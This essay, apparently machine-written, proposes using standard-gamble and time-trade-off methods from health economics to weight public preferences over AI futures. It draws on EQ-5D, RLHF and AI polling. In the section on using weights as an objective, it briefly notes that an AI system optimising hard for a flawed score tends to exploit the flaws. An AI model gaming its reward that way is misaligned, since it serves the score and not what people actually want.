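# Standard gamble and time trade-off as a template for measuring public preferences over AI futures

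## What a health-state weight is and why AI researchers might want one

A health-state weight is a number for how good it is to live in a given state of health, such as blindness or a life with frequent headaches. On the usual scale, 1 stands for full health and 0 for being dead. Health economists get the number by asking people, often members of the general public, how large a risk of death they would accept to avoid the state (a standard gamble) or how many years of life they would give up to avoid it (a time trade-off). Health services use the weights when deciding which treatments to pay for.

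AI poses a similar measurement problem. It could lead to futures that differ enormously in who holds power, how people spend their days and whether anyone is left alive, and governments and AI companies are already making decisions that affect how likely each future is. Opinion polls show that many people are worried, but they rarely show how much of one good thing people would give up to get another. Health economists have worked for about fifty years on questions that measure such trade-offs.

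### Why a health service needs a number

Demand for health care exceeds supply, so every health service rations, openly or otherwise. Oliver, in *Methods for Valuing Health in Economic Evaluation*, a set of slides from the London School of Economics, starts from this fact. An official may have to choose between a treatment that lengthens life and one that makes life easier, and needs a unit that covers both. The most common one is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in a worse state counts for less, in proportion to its weight:

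QALYs = (years in first state × its weight) + (years in second state × its weight) + …

In Oliver's example, blindness has a weight of 0.6, so five years of blindness make 3 QALYs, while five years of full health make 5. Restoring a blind person's sight for those five years gains 2 QALYs, as much as giving somebody two extra years in full health. Officials can divide the cost of each treatment by the QALYs it gains and compare the results.

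The arithmetic makes sense only on a cardinal scale, where the sizes of the gaps between weights are meaningful as well as their order. Oliver's illustrative weights for deafness, blindness and paralysis are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Anyone who uses them has to accept that raising one person from 0.3 to 0.6 does exactly as much good as raising another from 0.6 to 0.9, a claim that a ranking of the three conditions alone would not support.

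The easiest way to put a number on a health state is to ask people to mark where it belongs on a line from 0 to 100. Researchers have done this many times and found that the marks depend on things that have little to do with health. Wiedermann and Frick (2014), in *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, list several. Respondents avoid the ends of the line and move their mark according to which other states are on the page. The direction of the line and the hand that holds the pen may also affect the mark. Wiedermann and Frick conclude that such ratings are good only for ranking states.

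Oliver's more basic complaint is that the respondent never chooses anything. Someone who marks a health state at 70 gives up nothing and has not agreed that ten years in that state are worth seven in full health, yet a QALY calculation would proceed as though they had.

### Reading a value off a sacrifice

The standard gamble and the time trade-off both replace the mark with a choice. An interviewer offers two options and adjusts one until the respondent finds them equally good. The weight is calculated from what the respondent was willing to give up at this indifference point. Wiedermann and Frick give an example of each method. A respondent who is indifferent between staying ill for certain and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of full health and a 0.2 chance of death gives the illness a weight of 0.8. Another, who finds ten years with frequent headaches as good as seven healthy years, gives the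 headaches a weight of 7/10, or 0.7.

The theory behind the gamble comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. *The Paradigm Shift From Patient to Health Consumer* places their 1944 work among the foundations of value assessment in health. The theory assumes that a person's choices between gambles are consistent in a few ways. The person can compare any two gambles and does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For any outcome between the best and the worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. Adding the same chance of another outcome to both gambles does not reverse the person's preference. If these conditions hold, each outcome can be given a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average, weighted by probability. Economists call each number a utility and the weighted average the expected utility.

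Like a temperature scale, this set of numbers has no natural zero and no natural unit. Somebody has to pick two outcomes to fix them, and these are the anchors. With full health at 1 and dead at 0, indifference at a probability *p* of full health gives

weight = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

The time trade-off involves no chance. It assumes instead that each year of life counts the same whenever it comes. Oliver notes that many economists consider the standard gamble better founded because it follows from the leading theory of choice under risk. Others think a measure of health should not depend on a person's attitude to risk. Other methods also use an indifference point. In a person trade-off, the respondent says how many people in a poor state of health would have to gain a year of life to match 100 healthy people gaining one. If the answer is 200, the weight is 100/200, or 0.5.

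The main practical drawback of these questions is that they are hard to answer. Wiedermann and Frick advise against putting them in paper questionnaires, because lay respondents struggle to find their indifference point without a trained interviewer or a computer program. Some people also refuse to trade away any length of life.

George Torrance, at McMaster University in Canada, did much of the early work. *Rethinking the eidos, genos, and diaphora of the health utility concept* credits Torrance and others with introducing health utility to the field in the early 1970s, on a scale that also allowed negative values for states worse than being dead. In 1972 Torrance, Warren Thomas and David Sackett published a model for choosing between health programmes by maximising utility. Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, found 164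 English-language articles from 1966 to 1999, with numbers growing fastest in the last decade of that period. The time trade-off was the most common method at 40%, followed by rating scales at 31% and the standard gamble at 29%. Analysts now use the weights in cost-effectiveness studies and in drafting clinical guidelines. According to *Rational decision making in medicine*, the rational course in such work is the one with the highest expected utility, for instance the most QALYs.

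Economists have also begun to ask how people would trade years of life against things other than illness. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) asked 20,000 people in seven countries about poverty and early death. The typical respondent would spend no more than about two years in poverty to gain one more year of life. If the extra year is itself free of poverty, a year in poverty is worth no more than about half as much to that respondent as a year out of it. The result shows that people will answer a life-years question about a social condition, and that the answers can be precise enough to narrow a policy argument. However, respondents know poverty or can observe it around them, which is not true of most AI futures.

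### What AI developers ask people now

AI researchers want numbers from people for value learning, which means inferring from human answers or behaviour what an AI system should aim at. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as building a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the system might do according to human preferences or goals. Researchers can fit the rule to what people do, as in inverse reinforcement learning, or to what people say they prefer. The system then learns to act in ways that score well. The main alternative, imitation learning, trains a system to copy good examples without an explicit score.

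The dominant technique for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that RLHF uses comparisons because nobody can give a paragraph of text a meaningful score, but most people can say which of two paragraphs is better. Developers collect many such judgments and fit a reward model that predicts how well people would like any given response. They then train the language model to score highly on those predictions, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Rawat also asks whose preferences are used. They often come from paid contractors who do not represent the public, and pooling their choices amounts to a rule for weighing people against one another, even if nobody meant to adopt one.

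Health economists distrusted direct scores too, but they asked people what they would sacrifice for better health, while AI developers asked only which option is better. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that the developers' approach loses essential information about how much better an option is. In the paper's example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. A rival model writes slightly better answers to two other prompts, each improvement worth 0.2 units. The rival wins two of the three comparisons despite adding far less value. The paper proves that no training method based only on which response won can guarantee finding the model people most prefer, however many comparisons it uses.

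Their remedy is to ask evaluators how much they would pay for the better response. Five people did so for more than 25,000 pairs, which reportedly took them only 6–10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This is a fairly weak test, since training on amounts should make a model better at predicting them. Training on the amounts also improved scores on an outside benchmark, Arena-Hard, which is stronger evidence.

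But Whitfill and Slocum set out to serve the preferences of a single developer, and nobody actually paid. Money is also an awkward unit for valuing an entire future, because what people would pay depends on how much they have, and some AI futures would change what money can buy. A risk to one's life or a number of years seems like a better unit.

*AI-megeddon*, a short University of Stirling essay from spring 2023, connects AI alignment with survey design. It argues that human feedback is a kind of survey, and that economists have been learning since the 1980s how surveys of preferences go wrong. Economists used one such survey to put a price on the wildlife lost in the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Later research found that answers to these surveys respond too much to trivial changes in wording and too little to changes in substance. The essay does not propose a standard gamble or a time trade-off,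 but both warnings apply to those methods too.

### What a weight for an AI future would do

An example with invented futures and numbers makes the possible uses easier to see. In the "caretaker future", AI systems do nearly all paid work and every household has a comfortable income, but no election can change how the systems run the economy. In the "self-governed future", people are just as rich and can still change how the systems run the economy through elections. On a scale where the self-governed future is 1 and a future in which everyone is dead is 0, suppose a survey gives the caretaker future a weight of 0.8.

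The weight implies a limit on acceptable risk. If the alternative is a certain caretaker future, a gamble on the self-governed future is worth taking if the chance of everyone dying is below 20%. Many respondents might be appalled to see their answers put that way, which is a reason to show them what their answers imply before anyone uses them.

Researchers can compare policies in the same way. Suppose a fast policy leads to the self-governed future with probability 0.70, the caretaker future with probability 0.25 and extinction with probability 0.05, while the probabilities under a cautious policy are 0.40, 0.59 and 0.01. If the caretaker future has a weight of 0.8, the fast policy scores 0.90 and the cautious one about 0.87. At a weight of 0.95 the order reverses, with about 0.94 for the fast policy and 0.96 for the cautious one. The two policies score equally at a weight of about 0.88.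 Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about the policy because they give the caretaker future different weights.

Economists currently rely on assumptions about how people value AI futures. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the roughly $10 million value that US policymakers place on a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes a utility function and derives from it that people should give up at least 70% of their yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Neither calculation uses what members of the public say about those futures.

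A weight could also become part of an AI system's objective. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies the general approach to a medical allocation problem. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) is closer to the standard gamble. It proposes that AI agents learn how cautious to be by giving their users lists of choices between gambles, such as a journey that takes either 14 or 16 hours and one that takes either 8 or 20. Errors would matter more in this use than in a health budget, because a system that optimises hard for a flawed score tends to exploit the flaws. This is why RLHF needs a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

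No published study appears to have put a standard gamble or a time trade-off about AI futures to the public. Existing surveys mostly collect ratings and approval. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people rated 71 brief statements such as "AI raises living standards", and in *my hobby running deranged surveys*, 6% of Americans thought building superintelligent AI a good idea and 75% a bad one. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, did pose a trade-off. Most of the 2,702 registered US voters preferred stricter rules even if that might mean losing the country's lead in AI, but Swartz did not ask how much of the lead they would give up.

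The closest thing to a standard gamble about AI is an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site whose users take a strong interest in AI risk. The poll, *quick polls on agi doom*, asked at what probability of "doom" it becomes unacceptable to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. The median answer was 1%, from at most seven people, and one commenter put the limit at 80%. Another objected that giving any figure means saying how many people you are willing to kill. A patient in a standard gamble risks only their own life, so this objection doesn't really apply to the health work, but a question about AI would have to make clear whose lives are at risk.

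The poll also left out most of the details needed to measure preferences with a gamble. It did not specify how good the good outcome would be, or what would happen if nobody built the technology. Readers also interpreted the bad outcome differently. Of the 21 people who said what they meant by doom, about 80% did not include a loss of human control.

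## Describing the outcome, and what polls on AI futures have found

People can't say what risk they would take to avoid a future until they know what it contains. Health economists had this problem with phrases like "poor health" and solved much of it by writing standard descriptions. Pollsters who ask about AI have mostly described the outcome in a sentence or less.

### How EQ-5D describes a state of health

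The best-known standard description is EQ-5D, a short questionnaire from the EuroQol Group, an international network of researchers. It has five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems or complete inability. This gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states, and researchers write each as a five-digit code. The state with no problems is 11111. Somebody with slight difficulty walking, slight difficulty with usual activities and moderate pain is in state 21231.

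No survey could ask about every state, so researchers value a sample and let a model fill in the rest. For England's value set, which appeared in 2018, Nancy Devlin and colleagues interviewed 996 people. Each person valued ten states by time trade-off, out of a pool of 86, and also made seven choices between pairs of states. A statistical model then estimated how much each level of each dimension takes off the weight:

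weight = 1 − (loss for mobility + loss for self-care + loss for usual activities + loss for pain + loss for anxiety)

Slight difficulty walking lowers the weight by 0.058, slight difficulty with usual activities by 0.050 and moderate pain by 0.084, so state 21231 has a weight of 1 − 0.192, or about 0.81. Each of the five dimensions has four levels below "no problems", so twenty reductions are enough to produce all 3,125 weights. The worst state, 55555, has a weight of −0.285, below the 0 assigned to being dead. NICE, which assesses treatments for the English health service, declined to adopt this value set because of doubts about the quality of the data, but many other countries have built theirs in much the same way.

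Adding up losses means assuming that severe pain does the same damage whether or not someone can walk. The older UK value set, for the three-level version of EQ-5D, partly dropped this assumption by subtracting an extra 0.269 whenever at least one dimension was at its worst level.

EQ-5D also has no dimension for many aspects of health, including sight, hearing and tiredness, so blindness counts only through its effect on dimensions such as mobility and usual activities. Researchers sometimes add a dimension, called a bolt-on, for a condition that the standard five describe badly.

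### Naming the disease

The standard descriptions do not name the person's illness, because the name can change how people value the state. Donna Rowen and colleagues reported an experiment in 2012 in which 241 members of the UK public each valued eight health states by time trade-off. Some respondents read that the cause was irritable bowel syndrome, some that it was cancer, and others saw no cause. The descriptions were otherwise essentially the same. The bowel label made no detectable difference. The cancer label had little effect on the values of mild states but lowered those of severe ones, by as much as 0.25 for the worst.

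People who read the word "cancer" presumably imagined things that the description did not mention, such as chemotherapy or an early death. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the weight will be used. An official comparing treatments for different diseases wants the same pain to count equally in each. But if people with cancer do live with more fear, a description without the label leaves out part of their experience.

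Small changes of wording may matter too. The worst level of mobility used to be described as "confined to bed" and is now "unable to walk about", which also fits someone who gets around well in a wheelchair. The worst state had a weight of −0.594 in the older UK value set and −0.285 in the newer English one. But the interview method and the statistical model also changed, so the wording can explain only part of the difference, perhaps a small part.

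In a survey about the future, "AI" could easily work the way "cancer" did.

### Futures without work

The polling firm Blue Rose Research has asked Americans most directly about the futures that AI companies hope for. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the firm's poll of slightly more than 2,000 US adults, chosen to be representative. In the poll, 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed one and 15% were unsure. Most respondents, 68%, wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. If there were a button to stop AI from advancing, 58% said they would press it.

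Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right", a future in which the technology works and nobody dies. The poll results are certainly discouraging for the industry. But the very short description "a world without work" leaves open whether people still have an income and who owns the machines.

In another poll, Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans about both. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that respondents had to imagine AI and robots doing almost all paid work. A plurality wanted every citizen to own an equal share of the robots and AI systems. Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to see the freedom to pursue their own interests as a good thing, but even in these groups fewer than 30% did. Respondents preferred a government job guarantee to a universal basic income as a response to job loss. People could therefore give quite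 different weights to two futures with the same household income, depending on whether the money comes as wages.

Blue Rose Research also published the wording of its questions in a 2026 set of slides, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. One question, put to 6,594 people on March 11, asked what the government's priority should be in managing AI. Funding new jobs and basic benefits for workers who lose out to AI, even at the cost of limiting tech companies' profits, was the choice of 58%, while 20% chose encouraging innovation so that America outcompetes the world, even if companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US".

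*Polling as Propaganda*, a response from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, calls this a false choice because new technology tends to raise workers' living standards too. It points out that the slides end by measuring which messages about AI win votes for Democrats, with an advertisement that warns of AI eliminating 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF also objects that the firm led with the alarming result that 69% expect AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, and played down the balanced result that 44% are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% are pessimistic.

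The complaint about the false choice is a good one. Each option combines several things, so a respondent who likes job support but doesn't object to profits must still pick a package. The charge of selective reporting also applies to ITIF, which leaves out a similar question from the same slide as the 44–41 result. That question asked about AI's long-term impact on society, and 18% gave an optimistic answer, 39% a pessimistic one, and 29% said they were not sure. ITIF also accuses the firm of priming respondents with talk of a rigged economy, but according to the slides, the "rigged" question came from a December 2025 survey and the AI questions from surveys in January and March 2026.

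### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Polls on the pace of AI development have offered different options, which explains why their results look contradictory. Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico on September 13–15, 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48% said that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, including "slow down", which 47% chose. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, although 58% would press the button in Blue Rose's poll.

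Opinion may have changed between September and November, but the differences in answer options could explain the results without any such change. A person who would like AI to slow down has to choose between pausing and carrying on in the Politico poll, and between pressing and not pressing in the Blue Rose poll. Only the Quinnipiac question lets that person give their actual view. The Politico options also include reasons, so someone who wants a pause but thinks AI is nowhere near good enough has no obvious answer.

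A few pollsters have mentioned what people might have to give up for the safer option. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The most systematic attempt is *AI Governance* by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on the subject. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), 2,036 people took part online between January 29 and February 4. They first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then saw the same principles with drawbacks attached, and finally chose between principles that conflict.

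Most support remained when questions included a cost. Accountability for harm had 87% support "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and verification had 86% even if it slows innovation. But these costs fall mainly on somebody else, so respondents give up little by accepting them. Support was weaker when the cost was to the country. With no cost mentioned, 83% wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) until people understand the risks better. But only 49% chose international coordination on AGI over keeping full US control, which 41% preferred. Axios reports that support for international cooperation dropped from 47% to 34% once respondents were told that the US would have to cede control.

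Even on child safety, which 90% rated "very important", Fathom found the public split between requiring checks before a product's launch and allowing a faster launch with monitoring afterwards.

Fathom's method is the closest to a trade-off in this group, and its "even if" clauses would be worth copying, but they don't specify an amount. "Even if it slows innovation" could mean a delay of a month or of thirty years, and a respondent who accepts the first might well refuse the second. A standard gamble or a time trade-off would vary the amount until the respondent changed their answer.

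### Why 65% against is not a weight

A poll percentage shows how many people oppose a future, but not how strongly they oppose it. Two invented populations could both poll at 65% against the caretaker future, in which AI systems do the paid work and no election can change how they run the economy. Everyone else in both populations gives that future a weight of 1. The opponents in the first population give it 0.9, because they would miss elections a little, while those in the second give it 0.2. The average weight is 0.935 in the first population and 0.48 in the second. If a government went by these averages, the first population would accept up to a 6.5% risk of extinction to get the self-governed future instead, and the second up to 52%.

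People's opinions about single features of a future do not show what they think of the whole. The caretaker future has no paid work and leaves most decisions to AI. Blue Rose found that 65% of respondents opposed a world without work and 68% favored human decision-making, which implies only that between 33% and 65% hold both views.

People may fear an outcome without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a survey of 3,008 registered US voters, taken from May 29 to June 3. About 27% thought it likely that AI would lead to human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Voters may not care about extinction, but they may also think politicians can't do anything about it, or have ticked "likely" to register unease. Surveys that ask directly how bad extinction would be are a better guide to people's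 preferences, and they belong with the standard gamble.

Teslo comes close to posing a gamble of this kind. Teslo notes that Anthropic's head of alignment has put the chance of human extinction above 10%, and writes that the public is being asked to run that risk for a future it finds unappealing. For people who prefer today's world, a poll is enough, because no risk of extinction is worth taking to reach something worse. But a poll doesn't show whether the 20% who welcome a world without work would accept a 10% risk of extinction for it or only 0.1%. It also doesn't measure how much risk the 65% would accept to leave such a world once they were in it, as a weight would.

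### Rejected premises and filled gaps

The amateur pollster who found 6% of Americans in favour of building superintelligent AI also tried to find out why so many people turn down abundance. The first version of the question asked whether the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked, for as long as they liked, and still live well, with robots doing the rest. Only 51% said yes, and 25% were opposed. The pollster suspected that robots had made people think of lost jobs, so the second version replaced them with magic that created goods out of nothing, without taking them from anyone. Support fell to 38% and opposition rose to 34%. A third version, without robots or magic, gave everyone ten times their present income after inflation, and 39% were in favour and 19% against.

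Each survey had about 200 to 500 respondents, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance, but the fall from 51% to 38% is probably real. It suggests that taking AI out of the description does not necessarily make a future more attractive, though magic is a poor control because it is strange in its own way.

Some people seem to have rejected the premise. One reader of the results argued that people suspect a trick when an offer sounds too good to be true, as they would if a caller promised to halve their car insurance. Another would have expected no benefit from the extra income because everyone else would get it too, although the question had already allowed for inflation. A third knew people who say "no" to living forever because they believe nothing can last forever. These remarks come from a discussion site and are not data on the public. But in all three cases people would be answering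 "no" because they don't believe the offer, and an analyst would record that answer as a low value for the future.

This problem is especially likely with AI futures, because they often include a promise that people have learned to distrust. In a Blue Rose survey of 2,716 people in March 2026, 56% distrusted the claim by political and technology leaders that AI will create economic gains for everyone. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If an interviewer tells these people that every household in the caretaker future has a secure income, many of them will imagine the payments stopping and value that future instead.

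Other respondents accept the premise and add their own details. One reader pictured the world of plenty two years on and called it hell. In another survey, of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, Swartz found that 70% expected AI to change their lives within five years. Of those, 43% thought the change would be negative and 25% positive. Pessimistic respondents like these will probably assume that any details the description leaves out are bad.

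Filling the gaps in a description doesn't always solve the problem. When the amateur pollster asked whether people would like to live forever in perfect health, 66% said yes, and those who objected often mentioned overpopulation and inequality. A new version of the question stated that both problems were solved, but the result hardly changed. Perhaps the objections were not the real reasons, or respondents did not believe the assurance. A survey on AI futures would do well to ask respondents afterwards what they had assumed and whether they found the description credible, and to report the weights with and without those who did not believe it.

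Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate 71 statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Asking about likelihood separately was a sensible precaution. However, the statements were only a few words each, with no long stipulations, so respondents had to fill in nearly all the other details themselves. For example, "AI raises living standards" is compatible with both the caretaker future and the self-governed one.

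### A fuller description of the caretaker future

The invented example needs more detail before anyone could value it. The table adds details, also invented, that the polls suggest people would otherwise guess at.

| Attribute | Caretaker future | Self-governed future |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | None; AI systems do it all | The same |
| Income | Comfortable and secure for every household | The same |
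| Ownership of AI systems | An equal share for each citizen, which nobody can sell | The same |
| Major decisions | AI systems take most of them | The same |
| Power to change course | No election can overrule the AI systems | Elections can overrule them |
| Control between countries | No country controls the systems alone | The same |
| Safety and personal freedom | As in a peaceful democracy today | The same |
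| Duration | Permanent | The same, unless voters change it |

The two futures differ only in whether people can change course and, as a result, in how long the arrangement lasts. If respondents gave the caretaker future a weight of 0.8, the missing 0.2 would be the value of keeping the power to change course. The polls suggest that this power matters to people. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), eight in ten US adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

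Blue Rose's results also cast doubt on whether the self-governed future belongs at the top of the scale. It has no paid work and leaves most decisions to AI, so many respondents may prefer today's world. Today's world would then have a weight above 1 for them, which isn't a problem as long as they still rank the self-governed future above the caretaker future. An interviewer should ask people to rank all three before offering any gamble.

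The word "AI" can't simply be removed from this description, the way "cancer" can be from a description of pain, because many people object to who makes the decisions, and so the decision-maker is part of the outcome. A study could still test for a label effect by giving a second group the same text with a permanent council of unelected human experts in place of the AI systems. Any difference between the two groups' weights would show how much of the objection is to AI itself and how much is to losing the vote.

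### Why the parts may not add up

Eight attributes at three levels each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 possible futures, about twice the number of EQ-5D states. Valuing a sample of them and adding up the losses, as is done for EQ-5D, would be a problem because attributes of AI futures tend to occur together.

Suppose a study shows people only futures in which paid work and human control either both survive or both disappear. The model is

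weight = 1 − *a* × (no paid work) − *b* × (no human control),

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. If respondents give an average weight of 0.7 to the futures that lack both, the study has found that *a* + *b* = 0.3 and nothing more. Work could account for the whole loss, or for none of it. A government considering a policy that protects jobs but not human control could not tell whether the policy would recover all of the 0.3 or none.

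The usual answer is to show futures with one feature of a pair but not the other. Health researchers can mostly do this, because people do have severe pain without trouble walking. With AI futures, it can again lead respondents to reject the premise. Teslo argues that people sense they would lose their leverage over institutions if they lost their labour. A respondent who thinks this way will not believe in a future where nobody works and the public is still firmly in charge, and will rate it lower, as though the public had also lost control.

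Even for credible combinations, the separate losses may not add up to the combined loss. In another invented case, losing paid work lowers a future's weight by 0.05 if incomes are secure, and losing a secure income lowers it by 0.15 if work is still available. Adding the two losses gives a weight of 0.80 for a future without either. Most people would surely put it far lower, perhaps at 0.40, because a job is what they would fall back on if the income stopped. Analysts can add a term to the model for each such combination, as the older UK value set did in a crude way. But eight attributes form 28 pairs, and with three levels per attribute, the pairs need 112 terms beyond the 16 for the basic losses. Estimating them all would take a very large survey.

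A first study would be safer if it valued a handful of complete futures and left adding up the values of separate features for later. Health researchers already take this approach for conditions that EQ-5D captures poorly, using written descriptions of a patient's life called vignettes. But the weight for the caretaker future can't be used to reliably estimate the weight for a future that differs from it in two or three respects, so researchers have to choose which futures to describe before the interviews.

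## Running a standard gamble

The standard gamble can be adapted to AI futures fairly easily, with extinction in place of death. But extinction happens to everyone at once, and people disagree about what makes it bad.

### The interview

The *Standard Gamble Interview Script* gives interviewers the whole procedure. The respondent first ranks the health states from best to worst. The interviewer then brings out a chance board, which shows Choice A, staying in one of the states for certain, on the left. Choice B is a circle on the right, with a yellow part for the chance of perfect health and a blue part for the chance of death. For practice, respondents imagine that an accident has left them with a limp, and that an operation would cure 90 out of 100 people and kill the other 10. They also imagine an arrow that spins and stops on one of the colours. The interviewer repeats the explanation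 for anyone who doesn't understand it.

The first two real offers are checks. When Choice B is a 100% chance of perfect health, nearly everyone should take it, and the interviewer asks those who don't why. When the chance is 0%, Choice B means certain death, and anyone who still takes it considers the state worse than being dead, which calls for a different procedure. The interviewer then alternates between high and low chances of perfect health, offering 95%, then 5%, 90%, 10%, 85% and so on. Once the interviewer knows which five-point gap contains the indifference point, they go through that gap one point at a time.

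For example, a respondent whose indifference point is 88% accepts the gamble at 95% and 90% but refuses it at 5%, 10% and 85%. The interviewer then tries 86% and 87%, which the respondent also refuses, and 88%, where the respondent can't decide. The interviewer records 0.88 after ten questions, including the two checks.

Researchers vary the odds in other ways too. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes "top-down titration", in which the chance of full health starts high and only falls. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) surveyed 302 UK adults online about seizures caused by brain tumours, using a single list of eleven offers from 0% to 100%. This format is quick, and the software can prevent contradictory answers. But steps of ten points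 are coarse, and respondents may drift towards the middle of the list. In the survey, 3% said they did not understand the task, and 56% found it at least a little difficult.

The visual aids matter less than one might expect. Gudex's *Standard Gamble user manual* reports that researchers at York found the usual boards too large and awkward to use, and replaced the wheel with a sliding scale. They also tried a version without a board, which respondents mostly completed by themselves, and it worked about as well as the one with a board in the main study of 335 people.

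### Why the answer is the weight

Write U for how good an outcome is to the respondent. If the respondent follows expected utility theory, indifference at a probability *p* of full health means

U(state) = *p* × U(full health) + (1 − *p*) × U(dead),

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = [U(state) − U(dead)] / [U(full health) − U(dead)].

So *p* is the state's position on the scale from dead to full health. If dead is 0 and full health is 1, the right-hand side is U(state), the weight.

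The derivation assumes that people weigh outcomes by the stated probabilities. People tend to misjudge small and large probabilities and to dread losses, so analysts may need to correct their answers. In the formula, *p* depends as much on both ends of the scale as on the state in the middle. Two people who feel the same about blindness will give different answers if one of them fears death more.

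### Chained gambles for mild states

Few people would accept even a 1% risk of death to get rid of hay fever. Oliver (2005) notes that using immediate death as the bad outcome makes the gamble too insensitive for minor and temporary conditions. Lalonde, Clarke and colleagues compared 39 healthy people with 35 on diets for abnormal blood fats and 30 with angina. Almost all the standard gamble scores were at or near the maximum, and the researchers could tell the groups apart only with a time trade-off.

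The usual remedy is a chained gamble, which replaces death with a bad but survivable outcome, the anchor state. Robinson and colleagues used one for seizures because they thought it unrealistic to trade a single bad day against death. It takes two steps. The respondent first chooses between the mild state and a gamble on full health or the anchor state, and is indifferent at some probability *r* of full health. An ordinary gamble against death then gives the anchor state its own weight, *q*. Putting the two together,

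weight = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *q*.

With *r* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.60, for example, the weight is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.90.

A direct gamble against death should also give 0.90. Oliver (2003), in *The internal consistency of the standard gamble*, shows that the two methods agree only if a respondent whose direct answer is *p* answers *r* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) in the chained gamble. Oliver tested this on 30 people, mostly students, using lengths of life in good health as the outcomes. On a scale from 0 for immediate death to 1 for 40 more years, the median weights from direct gambles were 0.75 for 10 years and 0.90 for 20 years. A respondent with these weights should give up a certain 20 years for a gamble between 40 years and 10 years once the chance of 40 years reaches 60%. But the median chained weight for 20 years was 0.96, which this respondent would give only by requiring an 84% chance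 of 40 years.

This was a small sample, but Morrison (1998), in *The Endowment Effect and Expected Utility*, found the same pattern in a survey of 414 people in the UK about road injuries. A permanent injury scored 84.6 out of 100 directly and 93.9 when chained. The longer chain gave the higher value in all eight such comparisons, some of which used chains of three or four gambles. Morrison's explanation is that people treat the certain option as something they already own and want extra compensation for giving it up. A two-step chain includes this extra twice instead of once. Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, removed the certain option by making both options risky. In theory the results should have matched the standard gamble's, but they did not, which fits Morrison's account.

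Chaining also makes every result depend on the value given to the anchor state. *Health state utilities for non small cell lung cancer* (Nafees, Stafford and colleagues, 2008) used a card labelled "worst health" as the bad outcome for all its states, then had each respondent value that card against death. An error in that last answer carries over to the values of all the other states. Robinson and colleagues' respondents gave the anchor state an average weight of 0.318, but an existing UK value set puts it at 0.100. For someone indifferent at *r* = 0.5, the weight for a seizure would be 0.66 with the first figure and 0.55 with the second.

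The anchor can even change meaning between the two steps. In *Patients’ Utilities for Cancer Treatments*, Jansen, Stiggelbout and colleagues interviewed 70 women with breast cancer, using six months in hospital after a serious accident as the anchor. The hospital stay ended in good health in the first step but in death in the second. In that second gamble, 36% of the women gave the stay a weight of zero, perhaps because they were thinking mostly of being dead in six months.

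### A gamble on the caretaker future

In the AI version, the respondent reads the descriptions of the caretaker future, where no election can overrule the AI systems, and the self-governed future, where elections can. Choice A is the caretaker future for certain. Choice B is a gamble with probability *p* of the self-governed future and probability 1 − *p* that everyone dies. An invented interview in the script's order might go as follows.

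| Chance of self-governed future | Chance of extinction | Answer | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Gamble | They prefer the self-governed future |
| 0% | 100% | Caretaker future | They prefer the caretaker future to extinction |
| 95% | 5% | Gamble | The weight is below 0.95 |
| 5% | 95% | Caretaker future | The weight is above 0.05 |
| 90% | 10% | Can't choose | The weight is 0.90 |

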